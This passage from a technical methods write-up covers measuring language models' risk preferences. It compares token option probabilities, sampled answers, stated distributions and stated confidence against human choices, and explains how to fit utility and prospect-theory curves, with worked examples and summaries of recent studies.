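- **The model's own answer frequencies.** An option probability of 60% should mean that about 60 of 100 sampled answers choose the gamble.
- **A probability fixed by the prompt.** If the prompt tells the model to choose the gamble with a probability of 60%, the option probability should be 60%.
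- **The frequencies of human choices.** An option probability of 60% should mean that about 60 of 100 people would choose the gamble.

A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a model assigns the gamble a probability of 98% and chooses it in 98 of 100 sampled answers, while only 60 of 100 people choose it. The option probability matches how often the model chooses the gamble but is 38 percentage points higher than the share of people who do.

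Agreement with the model's own answers is the easiest standard to meet. Single-token answers sampled at temperature 1 meet it automatically, as an earlier section showed. It takes an experiment to tell whether a given model's option probabilities follow the prompt or resemble human choices, because this varies between models.

### Telling a model how often to choose an option

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick et al., 2024) tests twelve models on short texts whose numbers imply a probability. In one, someone reaches blindly into a bag of 17 red and 99 blue marbles, and the text stops just before the marble's colour. A calibrated model would give "red" a probability of about 15% and "blue" about 85%. The prompts for the chat models also included an instruction to match the numbers.

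In tests by Lovering and colleagues, no model's option probabilities came close to those implied by the text. With 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, when a calibrated model would give about 50%. The researchers also scored a rule that always gives 70% to the likelier option. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the rule scored 0.15 on the marble texts, and the best model, GPT-3.5, scored 0.30. On a second set of two-option texts, the rule scored 0.17 and the best models scored 0.48. The order of the colours also affected the probabilities, with GPT-4o mini often favouring the first colour in the text and Llama 3.1 8B often favouring the second.

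Newer models have the same problem. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told six recent models to choose one letter with a given probability and another letter otherwise. The test used nine target probabilities from 1% to 99% and 12 versions of each prompt, which varied the letters and their order. Each open-weight model gave 480 answers per target, and each commercial model gave 120. Foster counted answers instead of reading token probabilities, but for one-letter answers at temperature 1 the two measure the same thing.

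When instructed to choose a named letter with a probability of 50%, Qwen3.8 27B chose it in 67% of its immediate answers, Gemma 4 31B in 75% and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in 81%. At the other target probabilities, Gemma 4 chose the letter with the higher target probability in all 23,040 immediate answers, at every temperature Foster kept. When the target was 1%, Nemotron chose the named letter 56% of the time.

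Reasoning made the choices more deterministic. At the eight unequal targets, the six models together chose the less likely letter in 52 of 14,400 reasoned answers. Following the instruction would have produced about 2,500. The table gives the average error over all nine targets, in percentage points. The last column shows the error when the models could also request random numbers between 0 and 1.

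| Model | Reasoning only | Reasoning and random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 |

A model that always chose the likelier letter would be off by 1, 10, 25 or 33 points at the unequal targets. Even if it split its answers evenly at the 50% target, its average error would be 15.4 points, and all six models did slightly worse. When they had random numbers to use, they did about as well as exact random draws would. The models could evidently work out what the instruction required, but their token probabilities did not match the targets.

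Showing the models their earlier choices made their totals match the target, but the choices were not independent. With a target of 50%, Gemma 4 chose each letter exactly five times in all 48 of its sequences of ten choices. Independent draws would do that in about 12 of them.

Something similar can happen inside a single reply. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Models and E-Models*, asked eight models to write a list of hundreds of numbers that followed a stated distribution, and recorded the token probabilities at each step. One distribution gave the number 4 a 20% chance and the other numbers from 1 to 9 a 10% chance each. At a typical step, DeepSeek V3 put nearly all its probability on one number, so its token probabilities missed the target by an average of 18 percentage points per number. Its token probabilities averaged over the whole list missed by less than 2 points, as did the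 frequencies of the numbers it wrote. Three other models behaved similarly. The remaining four, including GPT-4o and Gemma 2, were generally closer to the target at each step, though their probabilities were still too concentrated.

*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, a 2026 paper, tested whether models could produce numbers that follow a stated distribution. It reports that 10 of 11 models failed every test when each number came from a separate query, but that models had modest success when they wrote many numbers together. A researcher who asks for 100 choices between gambles in one reply will therefore mostly learn how the model composes a list, which is a poor guide to how it makes single choices.

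An ordinary menu doesn't specify how often a model should take the gamble, so these experiments don't make its option probabilities wrong, even if it takes the gamble 98% of the time. They do show that instructions are a poor way to control the probability. If you prompt a model to answer like a member of a group in which 60% take the gamble, it may well do so almost every time.

A share near 50% can result from the order of the options rather than from indifference. Foster tested Gemma 4 with reasoning on a two-player game whose payoffs gave no reason to prefer either move, and the model chose whichever move the prompt listed first in all 1,440 answers. Because Foster had balanced the order, each move ended up with a 50% share, even though the model never varied its answer to any one prompt. A risk study should report the two orders separately before it describes a model as indifferent.

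### Comparing models with people

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, gave 50 models the questions from 258 published experiments on people's everyday reasoning, on topics from moral blame to the movement of objects. Each model answered every question ten times. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average answers matched people's fairly well, with a squared correlation of 0.59 on the text experiments. But the spread of its ten answers to a question was only 38% of the spread across different people's answers. The figure was 72% for GPT-5.2, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus.

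Wu and colleagues also asked the models to state how people's answers would be distributed. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they measured how far each kind of distribution was from the human one, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The table gives the medians.

| Type of experiment | Ten sampled answers | Stated distribution | Experiments where sampling was further off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.29 | 0.11 | 91% |
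| Image | 0.29 | 0.14 | 88% |
| Video | 0.34 | 0.23 | 78% |

Sampling noise accounts for some of the gap. If people split evenly between two options and the model's probability for each were also 50%, the share of ten sampled answers choosing one option would still differ from the human share by 12 percentage points on average. But the small number of samples can't explain why the answers were so alike.

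The two methods also measure what Wu and colleagues call "distinct quantities". Sampled answers are the model's own responses, while the stated distribution is a prediction about other people. If researchers asked a model "What percentage of people would take this gamble?" and fitted a utility curve to the replies, the curve would describe the risk aversion the model attributes to people. That could be very different from the risk aversion in its own choices.

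Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a similar gap for opinions. They put 100 questions from American surveys to GPT-4o, once for each of 100 fictional respondents, and compared the answers with the real survey results. Matching the survey would have required changing 46% of the sampled answers. When GPT-4o instead stated the distribution for the whole population in one reply, the figure was 22%. The stated distributions remained closer to the survey than the sampled answers did, even on the 25 questions where the stated distributions were least accurate.

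When there are many options, a model's sampled answers can differ greatly from the probabilities it states. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked Llama 3.3 70B to pick a destination from 300 airports for a traveller leaving Indianapolis. In 300 separate answers at temperature 1, it chose Chicago O'Hare 97% of the time and Chicago Midway the rest. The distributions it stated covered 34 airports, with more than half the probability outside the top five. The distance between the sampled and stated distributions was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

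Huang and colleagues had no data on real travellers, so their comparison doesn't show which distribution is more realistic. A broad distribution can also be inaccurate. Across 20 descriptions of travellers, the 70B and 405B Llama models agreed on the most likely destination only 30% of the time. In the other cases, at least one model must be wrong about real travellers.

### How later training sharpens the probabilities

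During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and it scores best when its probabilities match the frequencies in that text. If 60% of the texts that begin in a certain way continue with A and 40% with B, the best probability to give A is 60%.

Later training turns this base model into an assistant, and much of it rewards good answers instead of accurate frequencies. If A earns an average reward of 0.6 and B earns 0.5, the model earns most by always answering A. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. With a standard form of this penalty, the best the model can do is

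new log-odds of A = old log-odds of A + (reward of A − reward of B) / β

where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.05, a reward difference of 0.1 adds 2 to the log-odds and raises A from 60% to 92%.

Jang and colleagues measured the change from later training by telling three base models and their assistant versions to choose options with given probabilities. On a 70–30 choice between two options, Mistral 7B's answer frequencies were off by 3 percentage points before later training and 30 points after it. Qwen 2.5 7B's were off by 8 points before and 30 after. A model that always chooses the likelier option has an error of 30 points on this task. Llama 3.1 8B's error on the task fell from 15 points to 2, but all three models' average error over the five tasks rose.

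The developers of OLMo 2 publish the model after each stage of training, so Jang and colleagues could follow the error as it grew:

| Stage | Average error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.24 |
| After training on example answers | 0.32 |
| After training on pairs of better and worse answers | 0.41 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.44 |

Qwen2.5-Coder had trillions of extra tokens of ordinary pretraining, yet its error was slightly smaller than that of the base model it came from, so extra training alone does not cause the sharpening. The sharpening also appears in other models. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) studied how models pick numbers and found that the later-trained version was further from an even spread than its base model in all 15 usable pairs.

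Raising the temperature is rarely enough to undo this. On some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, the logits of GPT-4o's top two options were more than 14 apart. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70–30 split requires a temperature of 14 / ln(0.7/0.3), or about 17. OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2.

In the formula above, later training adds an amount that depends on the rewards to the old log-odds. This is the same as multiplying all log-odds by one factor only if the reward differences happen to be proportional to the old log-odds, and the formula gives no reason to expect that. Such a multiplication would raise the scale k and leave the fitted curvature unchanged, as a later section explains.

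The evidence also suggests that later training does more than sharpen probabilities uniformly. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined how far the log-odds of two answer words move when the prompt states how common one of the answers is. In base models, they moved by 6% to 51% of the amount that probability theory requires, and the shift was the same for every text the models judged. After later training, they moved by more than the required amount in five of six model families. The shift also varied between texts, which would not happen if training had only multiplied the log-odds by a single number. In *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), training on preferred answers made a model favour the advantageous option more when it had to act in a moral scenario than when it only judged one. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the sharper probabilities.

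Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested token probabilities directly against 25.9 million responses from about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. They scored each model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each person's response, so lower scores are better. Overconfidence raises this score sharply. If 60% of people take a gamble, a model that gives that choice a probability of 60% scores 0.67 on average, and a model that gives it 50% scores 0.69. A model that gives it 99% scores 1.85, even though it favours the option that most people chose.

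Base models scored better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The differences were small but grew with each generation, from 0.02 standard deviations for Qwen2's chat models to 0.16 for Qwen3.5's. Overconfidence can't be the only reason, because it makes probabilities more extreme without changing which option has the highest probability, and the post-trained models also predicted people's choices correctly less often than the base models.

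Switching to base models would not by itself avoid the problem. In Lovering and colleagues' marble texts, the eight base models put 30% to 54% of their probability on the two colours, with less than half in seven of them. Comparisons between base and chat models also depend on the prompt. *Principled Under Pressure* reports that testing a chat model without its usual conversation format produced differences that a researcher could mistake for effects of training.

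### Asking a model how confident it is

A model can also state a probability for its own choice, but this number may be only weakly related to the token probabilities. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2025), in *Out of the (Black)Box*, asked GPT-4 to classify 10,000 news items about companies as positive or negative and then to state its confidence. They checked the answers against each company's same-day stock return. Unlike a choice between gambles, this task allows the ordinary test of calibration.

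GPT-4 was right about 72.5% of the time in the tenth of items where its token probabilities were most lopsided, compared with less than 50% in the lower tenths. Its stated confidence was much coarser, with 85% of the numbers exactly 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. The two measures were only weakly related, and the fifth of items with the lowest stated confidence had more lopsided token probabilities than the next two fifths. Stated confidence still helped to predict whether an answer was right after accounting for the token probabilities.

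The mismatch arises partly because the model states its confidence after writing an answer. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 stated higher confidence when the sampled answer was "positive", even for the same news item. In a risk study, suppose a model chooses the gamble in 60% of runs and always adds that it is 80% confident. Interpreting that confidence as a preference would give 80% for the gamble in some runs and 80% for the sure option in others, although the gamble's option probability is 60% throughout. Asking for the probability in a separate prompt, before any choice, removes this dependence on the sampled answer.

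The wording of the scale may also be a problem. When Chen and colleagues reversed it, so that 0 meant certain and 1 meant unsure, the stated numbers changed a great deal but the token probabilities hardly changed. Researchers need to run the same check on their own menus, because GPT-4 is an old model and newer ones may describe their own choices better or worse.

### Which standard a study needs

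A study that aims to describe a model needs option probabilities that match how often the model itself gives each answer under the conditions being studied. The sharper probabilities that later training produces are then part of the behaviour to report, and adjusting them to look more human would make the description less accurate.

If a model is used to simulate people, its probabilities need to match human choices, and only human data can show whether they do. A researcher can adjust the temperature until the model matches people on average. For example, turning 98% into 60% takes a temperature of about 9.6. Even if no provider allows that setting, it is easy to apply by dividing the recorded log-odds by 9.6. But changing the temperature can't move an option from one side of 50% to the other. If the model favours a gamble that most people refuse, the gamble's probability will stay above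 50% after the adjustment, so the adjustment needs to be tested on menus that weren't used to choose the temperature.

Stated distributions are the more promising starting point for simulating a population, although the evidence for them comes from everyday reasoning and opinion surveys. They also describe only groups. A 60% share for the gamble could come from 60 people who always take it and 40 who never do, or from 100 people who each take it 60% of the time. Adding personal details to the prompt may not help tell such people apart. When Binz and colleagues added facts such as age, nationality and questionnaire scores, the models' predictions of each person's choices barely changed.

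Following a probability fixed by the prompt matters when a model has to be unpredictable, for example to an opponent in a game, but not for either of these purposes. When a model does have to be unpredictable, Foster's results suggest giving it a random number generator and telling it which probabilities to use.

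## Fitting a utility curve to each kind of data

Suppose a model has a = 0.8 and k = 200, which makes it ten times as decisive as the model in most of the earlier examples. Its utility curve is u(n) = (n/100)^a, so saving 100 people has a utility of 1. Two menus set a sure number of lives saved against a 50% chance of saving 100. The gamble's expected utility is 0.5 whatever a is. Saving 40 people for certain has a utility of 0.4804, and saving 50 has a utility of 0.5743. The log-odds for the sure option are therefore

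sure 40: 200 × (0.4804 − 0.5) = −3.9

sure 50: 200 × (0.5743 − 0.5) = +14.9

The model takes the gamble 98% of the time against a sure 40 and practically never against a sure 50.

A researcher who knows only the two log-odds can recover both parameters. Dividing one reading by the other removes k:

(0.4^a − 0.5) / (0.5^a − 0.5) = −3.9 / 14.9 = −0.26

The left side equals −0.26 only at a = 0.8. It is −0.13 at a = 0.78 and −0.43 at a = 0.82. The scale is then 14.9 / 0.0743, or about 200.

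### Least squares on log-odds

With three or more menus, usually no single pair of a and k reproduces every reading. Least squares picks the pair with the smallest sum of squared misses. For a power curve, this takes four steps, starting from log-odds already corrected for order bias:

1. Pick a trial value of a and compute the utility difference d between the options in every menu.
2. Compute the best scale for that a, which is the sum of (log-odds × d) divided by the sum of d².
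3. Add up the squared differences between the readings and k × d.
4. Repeat for a fine grid of values of a, and keep the one with the smallest total.

Suppose the researcher adds a menu with a sure 45. The curve predicts log-odds of 5.6, but the model gives 7.0. Least squares on all three readings gives a = 0.794 and k = 200, so the odd menu hardly changes the curvature. The fitted curve misses the readings by about 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5.

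### Risk aversion as a ratio of two slopes

Buchanan and Foster use a utility function that turns the fit into an ordinary linear regression. Their portfolios have an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in percent, and the utility of a portfolio is

V = μ − βR, with R = σ² + μ²

R is the average squared return, and a positive β means risk aversion. Multiplying by k gives the log-odds between two portfolios:

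log-odds = k × (difference in μ) − kβ × (difference in R)

The regression has one slope for return, which estimates k, and one for R, which estimates −kβ. Dividing the second by the first and changing the sign gives β. For Gemma 4 31B the slopes are 1.482 and −0.0066, so β is 0.0045. A more decisive model with the same risk attitude would have larger slopes in the same ratio. For the commercial models, Buchanan and Foster estimate the same two slopes from sampled answers using the likelihood method described below.

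The fitted curves were risk averse for all twelve models, with β ranging from 0.003 for Qwen3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Among the commercial models, β was 0.007 for GPT-4o and 0.004 or 0.005 for the other four. According to the curves, a portfolio with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20% is equivalent to a guaranteed return of 10.7% for Qwen3 8B and 6.3% for Ministral.

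A chooser with this much risk aversion would still accept a lot of risk. It would choose a safer portfolio, with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, over that one only if β exceeded 7/419, or 0.017. All twelve models in the study have a β below that, so they should favour the riskier portfolio.

With the quadratic curve, utility peaks at a return of 1/(2β), which is 44% for Ministral, and falls as returns rise further. Some of the portfolios have standard deviations of 55%, so their returns can exceed this peak. β is therefore best read as a summary of choices on these menus.

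### What the errors mean when nothing is random

Log-odds read directly from the model contain no sampling noise, so the miss at the sure 45 in the three-menu example means that the model's choices do not follow the power curve exactly. Buchanan and Foster therefore use such misses to check whether they chose the right utility function.

They still report standard errors. With deterministic readings, a standard error can describe how much the estimate would change if the researcher drew other menus from the same pool. That interpretation is only approximate here, because an algorithm picked the menus to make the slopes as precise as possible. The standard errors also don't account for changes to the pool or the prompt. The table gives β for the main menus, for menus drawn at random, and for the main menus under two other wordings. The standard errors in the first column are at most 0.0004.

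| Model | Main menus | Random menus | Compact wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0030 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0047 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0100 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0080 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0096 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
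| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0051 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |

Changing the menus moved β by at most 12%, but changing the wording moved it far more for some models. Ministral, the most risk-averse model under the main prompt, looks about average under the other two prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B becomes almost risk neutral when the prompt lists the options compactly.

The scale was less stable than β across menus. It was 7–47% higher on the random menus, where the utility function explained 48–71% of the variation, compared with 89–98% on the main menus. The scale may differ because log-odds level off when one portfolio is much better. The main menus contain larger differences in return and risk, so a straight line fitted to them would be flatter.

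Buchanan and Foster also tested the estimator on models whose risk aversion they had set. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards a β of 0.0001 or 0.0045, then estimated β on menus the model had not seen in training. The estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. They write that both targets lie inside the 95% confidence intervals, but both are outside the intervals given by their published standard errors, 0.000003 and 0.000017. The estimates are close enough for most purposes, but the intervals are too narrow because they are calculated as if small systematic departures from the curve were chance.

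### When more risk aversion predicts more gambling

If every outcome is positive, utility differences under the power curve vanish as *a* approaches zero. According to Buchanan and Foster, *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2018) shows that a logit model with this property can fail to identify risk aversion. Buchanan and Foster made utility linear in β partly for that reason.

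Suppose the menu offers a choice between saving 40 lives for certain and a gamble with equal chances of saving 100 or 10. With k = 200, the predicted share of sure choices rises from 86% at a = 0.3 to 97% at a = 0.15, then falls to 87% at a = 0.05 and 61% at a = 0.01, even though a lower exponent means more risk aversion. A model that takes the sure option about 87% of the time could therefore have an exponent near 0.3 or near 0.05. Choices on other menus may show which is correct, but the fitting software can still stop at the wrong one.

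With Buchanan and Foster's function, the utility difference changes at a constant rate as β rises, so this reversal cannot happen. A researcher who wants to keep the power curve can rescale utility within each menu, so that the worst prize counts as 0 and the best as 1. The gamble above is then always worth 0.5, and the sure 40 is worth

(40^a − 10^a) / (100^a − 10^a)

which rises steadily as a falls. The drawback is that k then measures decisiveness relative to each menu's range of prizes.

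### A likelihood for counts and for option probabilities

Least squares on log-odds does not work for sampled answers once a menu is unanimous, because its observed log-odds are infinite. The standard method for counts is maximum likelihood, which picks the a and k under which the observed counts are most probable. If Y of n answers to a menu choose the sure option and the curve predicts a probability p for it, the quantity to maximise is the sum over menus of

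Y ln p + (n − Y) ln(1 − p)

where p comes from the logit choice rule. Adding a constant to the predicted log-odds can absorb an average bias towards label A. Here the standard errors have their usual meaning, because another round of sampling really would give other counts.

The same formula accepts option probabilities. The researcher puts the model's option probability in place of Y and sets n to 1. With the two original menus, this recovers a = 0.8 and k = 200, just as the log-odds did. (The standard errors that the software prints are wrong in this case, for the reason given earlier in connection with Sun and Zhang's diaper experiment.)

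The two methods give different estimates when the curve cannot match every reading. In the three-menu example, the likelihood also gives a = 0.794, but k = 230 instead of 200. The fitted curve then predicts log-odds of 17.6 for the sure 50, while the model's reading was 14.9. Least squares penalises that miss heavily, but the miss barely changes the likelihood, since both figures mean a probability above 99.9999%. Least squares therefore suits a researcher who trusts the curve across the whole range of menus, while the likelihood is safer for one who cares mainly about where the model switches.

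On the menu with the sure 50, a commercial interface would probably leave the gamble's label out of the list it returns. If that list shows only that the log-odds are at least 10, this bound, together with the exact log-odds of −3.9 from the other menu, still limits a to between 0.756 and 0.816, and k to at least 147.

### What unanimous answers leave unknown

Suppose the researcher can only sample answers, and collects a set of 20 for each of the two original menus. When the sure amount is 50, the model chooses it all 20 times in almost every set. When the sure amount is 40, the model chooses the gamble all 20 times in about two-thirds of sets.

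Unanimous answers only rank the options. The gamble ranks above a sure 40, so 0.4^a is below 0.5 and a is above 0.756. It ranks below a sure 50, so a is below 1. Every value of a between these limits fits equally well, because raising k can bring the predicted shares as close to 0% and 100% as needed. The likelihood keeps rising with k, so the fitting software stops at an arbitrary large k and reports a value of a that depends on where the search began.

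The problem remains if 19 of the 20 answers choose the gamble over a sure 40 and one chooses the sure 40. In the best fit, a then approaches 0.756 while k again grows without limit. This fit matches the 5% share exactly and still predicts that every answer will choose the sure 50. The researcher needs at least two menus with mixed answers to estimate both parameters.

The best remedy is to use menus where the model is closer to indifferent between the options. The model switches to the sure option at about 42 lives, and with sure amounts of 41, 42 and 43 it takes that option 12%, 48% and 86% of the time. Twenty answers to each of these three menus give standard errors of about 0.004 for a and 50 for k. The researcher can find the switching point by repeatedly trying a sure amount between the highest one refused and the lowest one accepted.

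Priors and penalties also make the fit finite, but the estimate of a then reflects the researcher's choice of menus. A penalty subtracts an amount from the log-likelihood that grows as k moves away from a plausible value, and a prior does the same in Bayesian terms. When all 40 answers are unanimous, the penalised fit puts a at about 0.87 because that value lies well between the two limits. If the second menu had offered a sure 60 instead of 50, the same model would have given equally unanimous answers, but the fit would have put a at about 1.0. A Bayesian analysis that reports the whole range of plausible values avoids the false impression that the data identify a single value of a, provided the reader looks at the range and not just the average.

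When no more queries are possible, the researcher should report an interval for a, from 0.756 to 1, which corresponds to a certainty equivalent between 40 and 50 lives. If a were outside this interval, the model would have given the less likely answer 20 times in a row on one of the two menus, which has a probability of at most about one in a million. The data also put a lower limit on k, about 53 at the 95% level, but no upper limit.

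Marks and Vollberg fitted prospect-theory models with a free scale to sampled choices between gambles and sure amounts. When a fitted model predicted at least 98% of the choices correctly, they printed the loss-aversion parameter and the difference between the gain and loss exponents in brackets and drew no conclusions from them. In their stock-trading task, five of the six combinations of language model and prompt format reached this threshold. In the sixth, kimi-k2.5 had a loss aversion of 1.007, where 1 means that losses and gains weigh the same.

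Marks and Vollberg call the rule conservative, and it can discard useful information. A model that always takes the gamble over a sure 41 and never over a sure 43 has an exponent between 0.777 and 0.821, even if its answers barely constrain k. They also tried to keep menus informative by drawing half of the sure amounts in their main task from within 20% of the gamble's average payoff. This works for a model close to risk neutral. But for a 50% chance of 100, the range is 40 to 60, and a model with a = 0.6 switches below it, at 31.5.

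### Curvature from stated amounts

If a model says that a probability p of winning x is worth a sure c, the certainty equivalent formula, solved for a, gives

a = ln p / ln(c/x)

Models may prefer round numbers, which would distort the estimated exponent. For the usual gamble, a model with an exponent of 0.80 that rounds its answer from 42 lives to 40 would appear to have an exponent of 0.76, and rounding to 45 would make it appear to be 0.87. Stated amounts cannot be used to estimate k. Their spread across samples measures how much the model's statements vary, which may differ from how much its choices vary.

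The result also depends on whether the researcher averages the answers before or after converting them to exponents. Suppose three samples give 35, 40 and 50. Converting each to an exponent and averaging the exponents gives 0.81, converting the average amount gives 0.79, and converting the median amount gives 0.76. A study should choose one of these methods in advance and publish the individual answers. Gambles with two non-zero prizes have no closed formula for a, but the researcher can search for the value of a that brings the predicted amounts closest to the stated ones.

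The same calculation works for certainty equivalents inferred from choices. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, had Qwen 2.5 32B choose between gambles and sure payoffs 100 times per menu at temperature 1. They took the point of indifference as the certainty equivalent, then fitted prospect theory by least squares on the amounts. For gains, the exponent was 1.062 and the probability weighting function was almost linear, so the model was close to risk neutral.

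The prizes ran from 20 to 200. In a least-squares fit on raw amounts, a 10% miss on the largest prize counts 100 times as much as a 10% miss on the smallest, so the large gambles dominate the fit. Dividing each amount by its prize first would make equal percentage misses count equally. The loss estimates may also be unreliable. Loss aversion was 1.542 with the neutral prompt. When the prompt gave the model a male or a female identity, loss aversion was exactly 0.800 in both cases, and the other two loss parameters were exactly 0.600 and 0.700. Such round, identical values may mean that the fitting software stopped at limits set beforehand.

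### How recent prospect-theory fits collected their choices

Five recent studies fitted prospect theory to language models, and all five used sampled answers. One of them, *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025), compared prospect theory with about eight other families of utility function.

| Study | Answers collected | Method | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* | 256 per menu, 35 menus, temperature 0.7 | Maximum likelihood | Fixed at 1 |
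| Ge and colleagues | 10 per prompt, temperature 1 | Fit to choices | Free, separate for gains and losses |
| Marks and Vollberg | 1 per menu, 45 or 90 menus, 30 runs per model, temperature 0.5 requested | Maximum likelihood | Free |
| Corazzini and colleagues | 100 per menu, temperature 1 | Least squares on inferred certainty equivalents | None |
| Wang, Li and Chen | 1 per menu | Bayesian, with priors | Free |

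The differences in temperature can affect the exponent only in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, because that paper fixes the scale. Its prompts also included some of the model's previous choices, so the 256 answers to a menu were not independent draws from one distribution.

That study also shows how a large sample can give a false sense of precision. For Llama 3.1 8B, the 95% interval for the exponent is only 0.578 to 0.592, yet the fitted model misses the actual choice shares by an average of 33 percentage points. Wang and colleagues computed their intervals by simulating new choices from the fitted model, which assumes that model is correct. They recommend checking the fit before interpreting any parameter, and the fit for Llama 3.1 8B does not meet their thresholds.

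Passing the thresholds does not guarantee a reliable estimate either. Qwen2.5 7B passes, with an average miss of under 5 percentage points, but its estimated loss aversion is 0.010, apparently the lowest value the search allowed. When the researchers replaced some of the numerical probabilities with phrases such as "highly likely", the estimate rose to 4.000, apparently the highest value allowed, with an interval from 0.010 to 4.000. The model's choices therefore contain almost no information about loss aversion. When an estimate is at the edge of its permitted range, researchers should report which values the data rule out, as they would for a unanimous menu, and should not interpret the point estimate.

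Marks and Vollberg computed their intervals by resampling whole runs, each with its own menus and question order. The intervals account for variation from the choice of menus and from sampling. They point out that the intervals do not apply to other models, later versions or other prompts.

### Checking the curve on held-out menus

A fitted curve should predict choices on menus that were not used to fit it. To test this, the researcher holds out whole menus, in both orders of the options, because holding out some of the 20 answers to a menu would test only whether the sampling is stable.

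Wang, Li and Chen warn that many earlier studies interpreted a utility function without checking how well it predicted choices. In their tests, each model's best utility function predicted 94% of held-out choices for the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B and 83% for the assistant version of Qwen2.5 7B. It predicted 70% and 75% for the two base models. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it predicted only 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so a fitted exponent would describe very little of that model's behaviour.

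A utility curve's accuracy needs to be compared with that of a rule that always predicts the same option, and with the best possible accuracy. If a model takes the safe option in 90% of menus, always predicting "safe" is right 90% of the time. The best possible accuracy is below 100% because the choices are partly random. On menus with a sure 41, 42 and 43, even the true curve from the running example would predict only 75% of single answers correctly. Accuracy therefore falls when a researcher picks menus near indifference, as they should. Comparing predicted with observed choice shares or log-odds avoids this problem.

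Held-out menus are most useful when they are of a different kind from the fitted ones, because curvature and probability weighting can't be distinguished using only menus at even odds. At even odds, a model with a = 0.8 and no weighting switches at 42 lives, and so does a model with a straight utility curve and Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function. For a 25% chance of 100 lives, though, the first model switches at about 18 and the second at about 29. If the alternative is a sure 23, the first model therefore takes the sure option and the second takes the gamble.

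Even with varied menus, the theory that predicts best can be the wrong one. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, simulated noisy certainty equivalents for 50 gambles, with five probabilities and a range of prizes. Half of the 20,000 simulated datasets came from expected utility with a curved utility function, and half from a theory with straight utility and curved probability weighting. Each theory had two free parameters. Cueva chose between them using five-fold cross-validation, which holds out each fifth of the data in turn. This method picked the correct theory for more than 99% of the datasets generated by probability weighting, but for only 68% of those generated by expected utility.

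The weighting function is more flexible, so it can imitate a curved utility function better than a utility function can imitate it. Cueva found that a narrow range of prizes makes the problem worse, because changes in the utility curve then hardly affect the predicted amounts. A researcher who suspects this can run the same test before collecting data by simulating answers to the planned menus from a known curve, fitting both theories, and counting how often the right one fits better.

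## How the choice of measure changes the fitted curvature

Sampling one-token answers at a different temperature changes the scale k but not the exponent a, so studies that use different temperatures can still produce similar estimates of risk aversion. Most other differences between measures can change the exponent, including averaging answers, switching the fitting method, rewording the prompt or letting the model reason.

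### Why a change of scale does no harm

If every log-odds reading doubles, the best k for each trial value of a also doubles and every sum of squared errors quadruples, so the same value of a still gives the smallest sum. Buchanan and Foster's risk-aversion parameter β is also unchanged, because it is a ratio of two slopes and both slopes double.

This works only if k is free to change, and in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* it is not. It also requires one-token labels and untruncated sampling, because otherwise the temperature does more than multiply the log-odds.

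The fitted scale can also change between versions of a model without a clear change in curvature. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 30 sessions of 90 choices on each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The fitted scale rose with every version, while the risk-aversion parameter did not differ significantly (p = 0.074, so a modest difference is still possible). Yet GPT-4o gambled more often than GPT-4, and GPT-4.1 more often still. Judged by gamble counts alone, the newer models would have seemed less risk averse. In the fitted model, the changes appear as lower loss aversion, less noise and a shift in the tendency to gamble regardless of the payoffs.

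### Averaging over the two orders

Suppose a model with a = 0.8 and k = 20 chooses between a sure sum and a 50% chance of $100. Its log-odds for the sure option are 1 when the sum is $47.40 and 4 when it is $64. The model also has an order bias of 3 towards label A.

The log-odds of choosing the sure $47.40 and the sure $64 become 4 and 7 when the sure option is A, and −2 and 1 when it is B. The model therefore takes the sure $47.40 in 98.2% of answers when it is A and 11.9% when it is B, an average of 55.1%. For the sure $64, the shares are 99.9% and 73.1%, an average of 86.5%. Converting these averages back to log-odds gives 0.20 and 1.86, which makes the stronger preference appear about 9 times as strong as the weaker one instead of 4 times.

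The table shows what happens to a curve fitted to these two menus as the bias grows.

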